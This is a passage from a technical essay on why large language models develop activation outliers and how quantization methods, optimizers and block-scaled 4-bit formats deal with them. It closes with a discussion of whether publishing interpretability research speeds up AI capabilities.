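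Comparing two equally good models, one with gates in attention and normalization and one without, after rotating both and quantizing them to 4 bits would settle the practical question. The closest evidence is the GatedNorm experiment, which used smoothing instead of rotation. Without smoothing, the model with GatedNorm lost 0.46 points less from quantization than the model without it. With smoothing, the difference was 0.25, so smoothing removed nearly half of GatedNorm's advantage without addressing what causes the outliers. Rotation usually works better than smoothing at 4 bits and might remove more of the advantage.

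## Whether outliers come from training choices that can be changed

Smoothing, rotation and prefixes all deal with outliers after a model has been trained. The measurements by Dettmers and colleagues made that approach look sensible, because outliers seemed to come with increasing model size and appeared in every layer at about 6.7 billion parameters. If outliers instead result from training choices, a laboratory that knew which ones caused them could avoid producing them.

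The link with scale was already in doubt, because simple 8-bit quantization ruined OPT-175B but did little harm to BLOOM-176B, a model of nearly the same size. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), at the AI company Cohere, asked in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* whether such differences were due to "nature or nurture". OPT and BLOOM differ in too many ways for a direct comparison to answer that, so the team trained one architecture from scratch many times and varied only the training settings.

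### One architecture under different settings

They varied four settings. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, gradient clipping caps the size of the gradient, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. The fourth setting was the 16-bit number format, either bf16 or fp16. Because bf16 uses 8 bits for the exponent and fp16 uses 5, bf16 covers a wider range of magnitudes in coarser steps.

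The experiments used models with 6 billion parameters because quantization did almost no damage at 410 million under any setting. Each model was quantized to W8A8, with a scale for each token and each output channel, and evaluated by its average relative drop in performance over eight tasks. The drop was 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1 and 1.36% with 0.001. Gradient clipping reduced the drop, while dropout increased it. Training in fp16 was worse than in bf16, and led to a drop of 1.73% with a weight decay of 0.01. In one layer examined closely, the rounding error of the activations was 6.9 times larger after fp16 training than after bf16 training.

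They then trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to completion with the best settings. Quantizing the largest model barely changed its performance, though the paper gives different figures in different places, from a loss of 0.26% to a gain of 0.08%. On three of the tasks it lost 0.01%, whereas OPT-66B had lost about 42% in earlier tests by Dettmers.

A model with nearly eight times 6.7 billion parameters can be easy to quantize, so that threshold describes only the models that Dettmers and colleagues measured. Their definition of an outlier didn't fit the models that Ahmadian and colleagues studied either, because its magnitude cutoff of 6 was too high to pick out any dimension. Ahmadian and colleagues tried other versions of the definition after corresponding with the LLM.int8() team, but none clearly correlated with how much quantization degraded a model.

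The experiment explains less about OPT than the contrast suggests, because the largest loss reported from the 6-billion-parameter comparison is 1.73%, far below OPT's 42%. Either the bad settings do far more harm in combination and at larger sizes, or something else about OPT was responsible.

Ahmadian and colleagues began by testing a range of settings, without a theory of outliers. They suggested afterwards that fp16 does harm because it turns very small numbers into zero more readily than bf16 does. This differs from the rounding explanation that Elhage and colleagues tested. If rounding encouraged outliers, bf16 should have been the worse format, because it has fewer bits for precision and rounds more coarsely than fp16. Ahmadian's team also used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in every run, so whatever Adam contributes to outliers did not stop a 52-billion-parameter model from working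 well in 8 bits.

Developers can also train against outliers without knowing their cause. *Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) reports that outlier channels appear early in training and are especially common in the residual stream. Its method penalizes the kurtosis of each layer's output and simulates low-bit rounding of the layer's input. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way on 20 billion tokens was competitive at W4A4 with an ordinary 16-bit model. *TWEO* (2026) supports the by-product view. It separates the effects of trained weights, embeddings and input text in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and argues that extreme outliers are artifacts of training that don't depend on the data.

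### Similar tokens and separate learning rates

He and colleagues were more interested in causes. They began with published explanations, such as LayerNorm's learned gains, and tested them one at a time before turning to the optimizer. Part of their account is an identity. Let $X$ be the activation table with $n$ tokens and $d$ channels, scaled so that its average squared entry is 1. Let $\kappa$ be their version of kurtosis, which compares the typical sizes of the channels and equals 1 when all are the same. Then

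$$n^2d\,\kappa+\sum_{i\neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}(XX^{\top})_{ab}^2.$$

The right-hand side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are. If the vectors all have the same length, it equals $nd^2$ when they are perpendicular and $n^2d^2$ when they are identical. As the vectors become more alike, the left-hand side has to grow, either through outlier channels or through correlations between channels. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the worst outliers also had the most similar vectors. Its kurtosis peaked above 1,000, and the average cosine similarity of its vectors peaked above 0.8.

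The identity can't explain why the growth is concentrated in single channels. Rotating $X$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged but can turn an outlier channel into correlations between many channels. Something else must align the growth with the axes, and He and colleagues found that the link between similar tokens and outliers depends on the optimizer.

SOAP, a newer optimizer than Adam, rotates the gradient onto axes derived from earlier gradients, rescales it as Adam would, and rotates the result back. The table shows OPT models with 125 million parameters, all trained without dropout and at the same learning rate. The Outlier Protected block is the team's design, which omits the usual normalization layers, and gated attention is Qualcomm's design.

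| Design | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before quantization | Perplexity at W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Ordinary | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

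Changing either the optimizer or the block removes most of the damage, and changing both removes nearly all of it. In their abstract, He and colleagues compare the last row with an ordinary model whose perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4. That comparison is less informative because the ordinary model also had dropout and a lower learning rate. The 63.4 figure is also very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 50 over three runs.

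When He and colleagues removed dropout, kurtosis rose in all three designs, from 25.6 to 46.7 in the ordinary one. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, had found that more dropout made quantization worse. The models differ greatly in size and training, so the results may both be right, but a setting that helps in one recipe evidently can't be relied on in another. This is a good practical reason to find out what causes outliers.

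He and colleagues tested the SOAP optimizer only on models of around 130 million parameters. They trained the Outlier Protected block at 7 billion parameters, but with AdamW, on only 6 billion tokens, and without a quantization test. A 1.2-billion-parameter version trained on 90 billion tokens also kept its kurtosis at least ten times lower than the ordinary design's. Making AdamW less adaptive reduced the outliers in an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model but slowed training considerably.

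### OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues started from a mechanistic claim, that Adam's axes cause the outliers. OrthoAdam is their version of Adam that works on rotated axes. For each set of weights it draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ and keeps it throughout training. It rotates the gradient $g$ to $\bar g=Qg$, computes Adam's running averages $\bar m$ and $\bar v$ from $\bar g$, and rotates the step back:

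$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,Q^{\top}\frac{\bar m}{\sqrt{\bar v}+\epsilon}$$

The finished model needs no rotation when it runs.

Besides the modified softmax, OrthoAdam needs a normalization with one gain for the whole vector. With all three changes, a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters reached a kurtosis of 3.0. Restoring a separate gain for each channel raised the kurtosis to 381, higher than the 230 that the same architecture reached with ordinary Adam. Separate gains also privilege the basis, so changing only the optimizer does not remove the privileged basis.

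The full combination worked at 1.4 billion parameters. The next table gives perplexity under simple rounding.

| Quantization | Adam, ordinary softmax | OrthoAdam, modified softmax |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.44 | 13.33 |
| W8A8, one scale per tensor | 15.19 | 13.43 |
| The same, with layer outputs also in 8 bits | 45.05 | 13.45 |
| 4-bit weights only | 3,578 | 13.6 |

These are large improvements over a weak baseline. When the paper appeared in October 2024, engineers could already quantize ordinary models to 4 bits with GPTQ, AWQ and rotation, but Kaul and colleagues didn't compare their method with any of these. The experiment is more valuable as a test of the Adam hypothesis, which led to a working method but only partly explains the outliers.

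### Muon and outlier-safe pre-training

Muon, an optimizer that Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids special axes without needing a random rotation. It treats the gradient of a weight matrix as one object. Any matrix $G$ factors into $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of the directions they define. Muon keeps the directions and makes the strengths equal:

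$$G=U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\mapsto\;UV^{\top}$$

Rotating the gradient to $GQ$ changes the update to $UV^{\top}Q$, which is the old update with the same rotation. Muon therefore meets the condition that Adam fails, so training with it should not favor putting large features on the axes.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They cite the study by Elhage and colleagues and describe Muon as a way to eliminate privileged bases, so their method is based directly on an interpretability claim. They trained Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The table gives excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, and perplexity before and after quantizing weights, activations and the cache to 4 bits. The last column gives the results when they also applied a Hadamard matrix inside the feed-forward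 blocks.

| Training | Excess kurtosis | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with Hadamard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 80,000 | 30,000 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 | 10,000 | 15.8 |
| Muon throughout | 361 | 11.7 | 800,000 | 24.8 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 13.5 |

Muon on its own barely lowered the kurtosis, but this does not rule out the Adam hypothesis, because Adam was still training the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output. Using Muon for the embeddings as well lowered the kurtosis to 361, but slowed training by a further 6% and gave a slightly worse model.

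The full recipe keeps Adam for the embeddings and adds two remedies: a normalization with a single gain, and a learned matrix next to the input and output embeddings. The matrix spreads the embeddings' outliers over all dimensions, and engineers can merge it into the embeddings after training. Adding only one of the remedies to Muon left a kurtosis of 67 or 703, depending on the remedy. Park and colleagues conclude that outliers spread through the whole network once they form anywhere, so the recipe has to remove every source. Rotation methods such as QuaRot inspired the learned matrix, so quantization research had by then contributed to a remedy based on interpretability.

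Kurtosis is a poor guide to 4-bit accuracy. The model trained with Muon throughout had a much lower kurtosis than the one trained with Muon but with Adam for the embeddings, yet its 4-bit perplexity was worse. Applying the Hadamard matrix made the model in the second row usable, while the Adam model, with almost the same kurtosis, remained useless. Muon evidently changed something important that average kurtosis doesn't measure.

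Park and colleagues then used the full recipe to train a model on a trillion tokens, at 98% of Adam's speed and with a third less memory. At 4 bits with plain rounding, the model averaged 35.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for a matching model trained with Adam and between 26% and 30% for twelve open models of similar size. With better quantization methods, the 4-bit perplexities of the Park model and the matching Adam model are much closer than with plain rounding.

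| Quantization method | Adam | Full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| GPTQ | 3,723 | 14.3 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

With SpinQuant, preventing the outliers during training lowers perplexity by 1.3 points, which is useful but much less than the difference between a broken model and a working one. QuaRot does no better than GPTQ on the outlier-free model, as expected, since there are few large values left to spread out. The case for removing outliers in training is therefore mainly that it makes quantization simpler. The evidence comes from models of 1.4 billion parameters, and Park and colleagues had not tried the recipe at 3 or 7 billion.

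The outlier-safe model was as good as the Adam model before quantization, even though it has no explicit gates. This also bears on the claim by Qiu and colleagues that rescaling by outliers is essential. When they replaced the swish function in the feed-forward blocks with a sigmoid, the largest activation fell from about 6,000 to 1,300, but the loss rose by 0.011. With explicit gates, the sigmoid version was slightly better than the swish version.

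The two findings are compatible if the model needs a large feature but not a large coordinate. A feature spread over a thousand coordinates can lengthen the vector as much as one enormous entry does, and so rescale the rest of the vector just as much, but kurtosis would not detect it. Park and colleagues saw something similar in attention, where their model still had attention sinks but the large values in its queries and keys were spread over many channels instead of a few. They did not check whether the residual stream holds a spread-out feature that rescales the rest.

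### Models without a residual stream

Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026) blamed a different part of the model. In *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, they start from a mechanistic claim about the residual connection, the step that adds a layer's result to the existing stream. Suppose a layer receives coordinates with excess kurtosis $\gamma$ and mixes all $d$ of them together. Each output is a sum of many small contributions, so it moves towards a bell curve. With a residual connection, each output also contains a copy of the old coordinate, which keeps its heavy tails:

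$$\gamma_{\text{mixed}}=O\!\left(\frac{\gamma}{d}\right),\qquad \gamma_{\text{residual}}=O\!\left(\gamma+\frac1d\right)$$

The derivation assumes that the coordinates are independent, which is not true of a trained model. It also requires the weight matrices to stay close to orthogonal. In a simplified analysis, updates like Adam's move the matrices away from orthogonality faster than updates like Muon's, and the difference grows with the model's width.

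Residual connections exist because deep networks are hard to train without them. Ji and colleagues trained networks without them by using orthogonal starting weights, a depth-dependent adjustment to attention, and KL-Shampoo, an optimizer related to SOAP. They trained 24-layer models on about 13 billion tokens and tested them on eight benchmarks where guessing would score about 35%. For quantization, all activations in a tensor shared one scale.

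| Precision | Residual, AdamW | Residual, KL-Shampoo | Residual-free, KL-Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 44.9% | 45.2% | 43.5% |
| W8A12 | 37.8% | 45.3% | 43.3% |
| W8A8 | 36.9% | 40.2% | 42.9% |
| W8A6 | 38.0% | 34.8% | 41.4% |

Changing the optimizer alone helps down to 12-bit activations, while the residual-free model keeps most of its accuracy at 6 bits. But before quantization that model is already 1.7 points behind the better residual model, and it trained at 1.7 steps per second, compared with 4.8 for the ordinary model with AdamW. Few developers would accept lower accuracy and slower training to avoid a problem that per-token scales and smoothing already handle at 8 bits.

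The theory also overstates the effect of residual connections. It predicts that residual models will have heavy tails whatever the optimizer, yet the outlier-safe model has residual connections and an excess kurtosis of 0.04. In the formula, a residual connection preserves existing kurtosis but doesn't create it, which may explain the low value, since Park and colleagues had removed the sources of outliers.

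### Peaks in models of the same size

The experiments that changed the optimizer to remove outliers used models with at most 1.4 billion parameters or, in the case of Ji and colleagues, models trained on little text. A 2026 survey by Chen and colleagues provides observational evidence for larger models. They ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens, through 27 open checkpoints and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each. The table lists six checkpoints with about 30 billion parameters each. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token uses only a small part of the model.

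| Model | Type | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Dense | 696,320 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 35,328 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Dense | 30,848 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Dense | About 1,850 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1,512 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 132 |

Peak activations differ by a factor of more than 5,000 between models of nearly the same size. Within a family, though, the peak usually grows with the number of parameters. In Qwen2.5 it rises from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 30,848 at 32 billion. Longer training had a smaller effect. In one family, Ling-mini, the peak rose by a third between 5 and 20 trillion tokens. Scale therefore seems to amplify the outliers that a model's design and training recipe produce.

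The survey is limited as evidence about quantization in two ways. First, it records only the single largest value, which is usually a massive activation, so it provides little evidence about outlier features. Second, a peak matters only relative to the values around it. The peak in Qwen3-32B is 23 times that in its mixture-of-experts counterpart, but the median of the vector containing it is also about 21 times larger (12.4 against 0.58), so the two peaks are nearly equally extreme relative to their own vectors.

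Chen and colleagues make no causal claim, and their survey couldn't support one, because the model families differ in architecture, data and training all at once. For example, the peak fell by a factor of about 19 from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5. Scale can't be the reason, because the comparison is between dense models of similar size. But Qwen3.5 has gated attention and replaces most of its full attention layers, and the survey can't separate the effects of those changes from those of different training.

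## How much current low-bit practice depends on outlier research

Three of the best-known open models released in 4 bits, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V4, give every 32 weights a separate scale and keep the sensitive parts of the model in 8 or 16 bits. Moonshot and DeepSeek also trained their models to tolerate the rounding. None of the three models uses smoothing or rotation on its 4-bit weights. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* contrasts these releases with the research literature, where most competitive 4-bit methods still begin by rotating or rescaling. All of these practices limit the damage from outliers, but it is much less clear that they came from outlier research.

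### Blocks of 16 or 32 values

A block-scaled format divides numbers into short runs and gives each run its own scale. MXFP4, an industry standard, uses blocks of 32 values and requires every scale to be a power of two. NVIDIA's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and an 8-bit floating-point scale, which can also take values between powers of two, and adds one more scale for the whole tensor. Each block's scale takes 8 bits, so the true cost is 4.25 bits per value in MXFP4 and 4.5 in NVFP4. The 4-bit values are floating-point numbers in both formats, with finer steps near zero:

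$$0,\ \pm0.5,\ \pm1,\ \pm1.5,\ \pm2,\ \pm3,\ \pm4,\ \pm6$$

The nine small numbers from Dettmers's example show how a block confines an outlier. In the second column of the table they share a block with the −67, and in the last two columns the −67 is in a different block. (The calculation ignores the slight rounding of NVFP4's own scales.)

| Original | Same block as −67 | Separate block, NVFP4 | Separate block, MXFP4 |
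|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| −0.29 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| 0.34 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| −0.53 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.50 |
| −2.11 | 0 | −2.11 | −2.00 |
| Mean error, all nine | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The −67 still ruins the precision of the other values in its block, but it doesn't affect values outside the block. In a vector of 4,096 entries, it affects 15 other values in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4, compared with all 4,095 under a single scale. Six outliers in six different blocks would affect about 2% of the other values in NVFP4 and 5% in MXFP4.

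This protection requires less knowledge of outliers than smoothing does. The processor computes new activation scales for each token, so the large values have to be few but don't have to stay in the same channels.

Block scaling is also older than the research on outliers in language models. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* traces the analysis of block-scaled numbers back to 1970, and mentions VS-Quant, a 2021 method that gave every 16 to 64 values their own scale. The obstacle was the time needed to rescale inside a sum. On an A100 processor, one rescaling takes about as much processing time as fifty 4-bit multiplications. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and AMD's CDNA4 chips now apply the block scale inside the matrix unit, though only at the block sizes that the formats define. A kernel still can't rescale individual channels, the limit that led to smoothing, but on these chips it can rescale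 each block of 16 or 32 channels with no extra processing time.

### FP8 training at DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, used small blocks to train DeepSeek-V3 before the new chips were available. It computed most of the model's matrix products in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives outliers as the reason for the design. It cites the 2024 study of massive activations, among others, for the claim that outliers often limit low-precision training, and says that a single scale per tensor is highly sensitive to them. DeepSeek therefore gave each token a separate scale for every 128 channels, and each 128 × 128 block of weights its own scale. In trial runs with models of about 16 and 230 billion parameters, the loss stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training.

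The matrix units in the processors DeepSeek used could not apply these scales, so its kernel moved the partial sums to slower general-purpose cores after every 128 products and rescaled them there. The report recommends that chip makers support group scales directly, a feature NVIDIA had already announced for Blackwell.

DeepSeek's report cites outlier research, which influenced the project mainly by helping to explain why one scale per tensor fails. The remedy would have been the same whatever had caused the large values.

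The location of the outliers mattered in one experiment. To save some work, DeepSeek tried using 128 × 128 blocks for the gradients of the activations as well, so that 128 tokens shared a scale. A 16-billion-parameter model trained this way diverged. DeepSeek hypothesizes that these gradients are much larger at some tokens than at others, which makes the shared scale too coarse for the smaller ones. Dettmers and colleagues used the same kind of descriptive knowledge, but here it came after the failure, as a possible explanation.

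### What the 4-bit releases have in common

All three releases are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many parallel feed-forward blocks called experts. OpenAI converted the expert weights of gpt-oss-120b to MXFP4, but not the attention layers, embeddings, output layer or the router that assigns tokens to experts. Moonshot AI made similar exceptions for Kimi K2 Thinking but stored the expert weights as 4-bit integers in groups of 32. DeepSeek-V4 stores its expert weights in MXFP4 and most of the rest in FP8.

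This mixed precision is coarser than that of LLM.int8(). Dettmers and colleagues picked individual columns by the size of their values, while these laboratories choose whole components by type. Outliers may have influenced the choice, since *Transforms for LLM Quantization* describes the experts as having few outliers. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the simpler reason that the experts take up much of the memory.

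A model's weights can work in 4 bits even when some of its activations are extremely large. A large activation can amplify the rounding error of the weights it multiplies, but the activation itself doesn't have to be rounded to the 4-bit values used for the weights. Chen and colleagues measured a peak activation of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, more than 7,000 times the median of the vector that contained it. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that GPT-OSS's real tokens have no massive activations, unless the two measurements covered different tokens or parts of the model.

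### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Quantization-aware training deals with whatever error remains. The optimizer keeps a precise copy $w$ of each weight, but the model computes with the rounded version $Q(w)$. Rounding is a staircase, flat almost everywhere, so its true gradient is nearly always zero and the weights would never move. The usual workaround, the straight-through estimator, treats the slope as 1:

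$$y=x\,Q(w),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial Q(w)}$$

Small updates then accumulate in $w$ until $Q(w)$ jumps to the next grid point. If rounding one weight down harms the output, training can push other weights up to compensate. GPTQ compensates in a similar way within a single layer, but here the correction covers the whole model and uses the real loss. The procedure works the same way whether the error comes from an outlier, a badly chosen scale or too few bits.

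The best-scoring remedy in the 2021 Qualcomm study of BERT was to retrain the model with simulated rounding, but retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek avoids most of that extra compute by simulating the rounding during post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, which it has to run anyway. It converts the optimizer's 32-bit weights to MXFP4 and then to FP8 for the multiplication. The second conversion loses no information, because FP8 has two more exponent bits than MXFP4, enough to cover the differences between neighbouring block scales in DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek could therefore reuse its FP8 training code without changes. When the model generates text for reinforcement learning, it uses real 4-bit weights, as it will when users run it.

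Other developers still release 4-bit weights that depend on the earlier methods, such as the Qwen team's AWQ version of Qwen3-32B and Meta's rotated Llama models. DeepSeek-V4 itself uses a rotation in the component that selects which earlier tokens the attention layers should read. That component stores and multiplies activations in MXFP4, which has power-of-two scales. DeepSeek's published code rotates these activations first, even though the model also had quantization-aware training there, but it does not use rotation in the ordinary attention path. NVIDIA's 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B has both weights and activations in NVFP4, which has finer scales, and NVIDIA's documentation for it has no mention of rotation. In these few cases, only the 4-bit activations with power-of-two scales are rotated.

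### Rotation and smoothing inside small blocks

Controlled tests show a similar difference between the formats. In *MXFP4 for LLM Inference*, Frumkin, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) quantized six Llama and Qwen models to W4A4 with many combinations of methods. Rotating each run of 32 values separately raised average accuracy by 1.17 points in MXFP4 but lowered it by 0.45 points in NVFP4. GPTQ, which has no separate treatment for outliers, raised accuracy by 1.32 points in MXFP4 and 0.78 points in NVFP4. With MXFP4, storing the activations in 6 bits instead of 4 raised accuracy by 1.74 points, more than either method.

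*Transforms for LLM Quantization* reproduces another table of W4A4 results, which shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average accuracy on four benchmarks. At 16 bits, the model scored 78.93%.

| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rounding | 69.32 | 74.73 |
| Smoothing | 70.30 | 75.70 |
| Hadamard within each block | 70.45 | 74.05 |
| Hadamard across the whole vector (QuaRot) | 62.90 | 74.10 |
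| GPTQ | 70.62 | 75.72 |
| GPTQ with Hadamard within each block | 73.65 | 75.84 |

These gaps are far smaller than the gap between smoothing and QuaRot on an integer grid with one scale per token. With small blocks, plain rounding already gives a usable model. Switching from MXFP4 to NVFP4 raises the plain-rounding score by 5.4 points, more than any transformation does in either column. Smoothing, which failed at 4 bits on the integer grid, is again about as good as the alternatives.

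A simple calculation suggests why a rotation can do harm in NVFP4. If a block contains the tensor's largest value, 67, and 15 ordinary values with a standard deviation of 1, the format stores the 67 exactly and rounds nearly all the others to zero, for a typical error of about 1 per value. A 16 × 16 Hadamard matrix turns the block into 16 values with magnitudes near 17, all at the top of the 4-bit range, where the steps are coarsest. Most of them round to the block's maximum, and the typical error nearly doubles. On an evenly spaced 4-bit grid, the same rotation would reduce the error slightly, to about 0.8.

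MXFP4 has more to gain from rotation because its blocks are longer and its scales are coarser. For example, if the largest value in a block is just above 3, a power-of-two scale that avoids clipping leaves the grid points 4 and 6 unused. Frumkin and colleagues recovered a quarter of a point on average by changing when the scale rounds up, without using rotation or any information about outliers.

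Results are mixed on how much of the vector a rotation should cover. QuaRot's rotation of the whole vector lowered the MXFP4 score by 6.4 points in the table, yet full rotations gave a small average gain in the tests by Frumkin and colleagues. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) found that 128 × 128 Hadamard matrices worked better than 32 × 32 ones in MXFP4, while matching the rotation size to the block size worked best in NVFP4. It also found a significant benefit from rotation in NVFP4 for one combination of methods. A rotation of the whole vector spreads part of each outlier into blocks that had none, so it should help less than a local one. That doesn't explain a loss of 6.4 points, and neither does *Transforms for LLM Quantization*. Engineers can't assume that a rotation developed for integer formats will help in these formats.

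### Pre-training in 4 bits

Training a model in 4 bits from the start is harder because the gradients need rounding too. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens. The model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for a version trained in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was about 1.5% higher by the end of training, and it did somewhat worse on programming.

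Hadamard matrices are one of the four techniques that NVIDIA added to the format. NVIDIA's paper cites *QuIP#* and *QuaRot* for them, and it cites Dettmers, SmoothQuant and outlier-safe pre-training, among others, for the harm outliers do. Training a layer takes three matrix products, which compute the layer's output, the gradient for its input and the gradient for its weights. NVIDIA uses Hadamard matrices to rotate the operands of only the third. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, rotating the operands of either of the other products made the loss worse. NVIDIA suspects that rotation adds rounding error, which can outweigh the benefit of removing outliers.

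*TetraJet-v2* (2025) also found that rotation in NVFP4 was harmful in the forward pass. It found a benefit for both gradients, but it used a much smaller model and rounded the gradients differently. Developers using MXFP4 may have more reason to rotate in both the forward and backward passes, as *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) does.

NVIDIA also keeps some layers in 16 bits. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these were 16% of the linear layers, most of them near the end. Training diverged when every layer was in 4 bits, but in the smaller model, keeping only the last four blocks in 16 bits was enough to prevent this. NVIDIA chose the layers by trying different selections. It also observed that rounding produced larger errors in the weight gradients of the last layers, but this gives little information about outliers.

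One of NVIDIA's other two techniques gives each 16 × 16 block of weights a single scale, so that the forward and backward passes use the same rounded weights. The second rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the rounded values are correct on average. Always rounding to the nearest value would turn many small gradients into zero.

*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) removed these techniques one at a time from a recipe that also includes HCP, a correction for channels with persistent outliers. The table shows how much higher the loss was than in 16-bit training.

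| Recipe | Gap to 16-bit training |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA's recipe | 0.94% |
| Full recipe with HCP | 0.59% |
| Full recipe without random rounding | 0.66% |
| Full recipe without Hadamard matrices | 0.73% |
| Full recipe without square weight blocks | 0.75% |
| Full recipe without the last four layers in high precision | 0.91% |

Removing the Hadamard matrices widens the gap by 0.14 points, and removing the high-precision layers widens it by 0.32. HCP is the best argument here for outlier research, since the recipe that includes it has a gap more than a third smaller than NVIDIA's. Targeting particular outlier channels can evidently still help when blocks are small.

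Methods that target outliers did less well in a similar experiment in MXFP4. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4*, trained a model with the gpt-oss-20b design from scratch in simulated 4-bit arithmetic. Hadamard matrices and random rounding together lowered the loss from 3.438 to 3.390, about two thirds of the way to the 3.365 reached with 16-bit training. The team did not test the two separately. With both in place, one way of clipping outliers changed nothing, and another raised the loss by 0.181. A separate correction meant to preserve outliers raised it by 0.007, although the team had not applied it to the experts, which hold most of the weights.

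The most helpful change addressed a different problem. A weight close to the boundary between two grid points can flip back and forth between them while its precise copy barely moves. (An outlier that keeps changing its block's scale can have the same effect.) Every 200 steps, the team looked for weights whose rounded version had moved more than four times as far as the precise copy, and reset those precise copies to the current grid point. This lowered the loss by 0.008, which is weak evidence on its own because the two values given for 16-bit training differ by 0.006. But in a longer comparison, the model reached a target loss in 16,128 steps with the resets and 18,432 without them, while the 16-bit model took 15,360.

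Outliers also cause problems in training beyond those related to the number format. DeepSeek found that sudden jumps in the loss of DeepSeek-V4, whose larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, consistently coincided with outliers in the expert layers. Limiting certain values inside those layers to between −10 and 10 removed the outliers without hurting performance. DeepSeek had seen this limit in OpenAI's work, and writes that it does not fully understand why its stability measures succeed. It trained most of the model with Muon but kept AdamW for the embeddings. A similar arrangement barely lowered the kurtosis in tests by Park and colleagues, so the remaining outliers are not too surprising.

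### Where the older methods survive

Mixed-precision decomposition is now used mainly in bitsandbytes, the software library through which Dettmers released LLM.int8(). According to *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, it never became the main approach because the outlier columns need separate handling. A minority of later methods handle them separately anyway. Serving software now mostly applies the idea more coarsely, by keeping whole layers or components at higher precision.

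Widely used toolkits for preparing models offer both smoothing and rotation. NVIDIA's Model Optimizer and the vLLM project's LLM Compressor both include SmoothQuant, AWQ, GPTQ and Hadamard rotations. Their inclusion doesn't show how often developers choose them, but some software applies rotation by default. When llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, quantizes the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, it rotates them first for most common model shapes.

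Older hardware also keeps these methods in use. Most processors that serve models today predate Blackwell and can't apply block scales in their matrix units. On those processors, changing the scale every 32 values slows down the multiplication of 4-bit activations and weights, so engineers have a reason to flatten the activations first and use one scale per token.

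## What the case shows about interpretability research speeding up AI capabilities

Some AI safety researchers worry that published interpretability findings help other people build stronger or cheaper AI. Quantization is a natural case for checking this, because it made large models cheaper to run and its history includes a good deal of research on what happens inside them.

### The argument about publishing

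Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, asked whether interpretability findings might advance capabilities (what AI systems can do) faster than alignment (getting the systems to do what people intend). They described three ways this could happen. An interpretability study might reveal a change that improves models, or it might give someone else the idea for one. Its tools might speed up ordinary development, for example by quickly showing whether a model has learned a particular concept.

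They had little evidence that any of this had happened. They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, and of only two capabilities papers with interpretability work as a core motivation. But they thought that tools good enough to help with alignment would probably help capabilities in proportion, so the lack of spillover might mean that interpretability was still too weak to be useful for either. They also expected a few findings to account for most of the effect, which would make a run of harmless papers weak evidence that the next one would be harmless. They advised showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

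The researchers they asked disagreed. Nate Soares wanted a large interpretability community that shared its findings only among its members. Neel Nanda thought that the field needed to grow, that secrecy would hinder this, and that trying to track indirect effects on capabilities was paralysing. Stephen Casper pointed out that methods for making networks more interpretable tend to make them perform worse. His list of such methods includes compression, the closest topic to quantization in the post.

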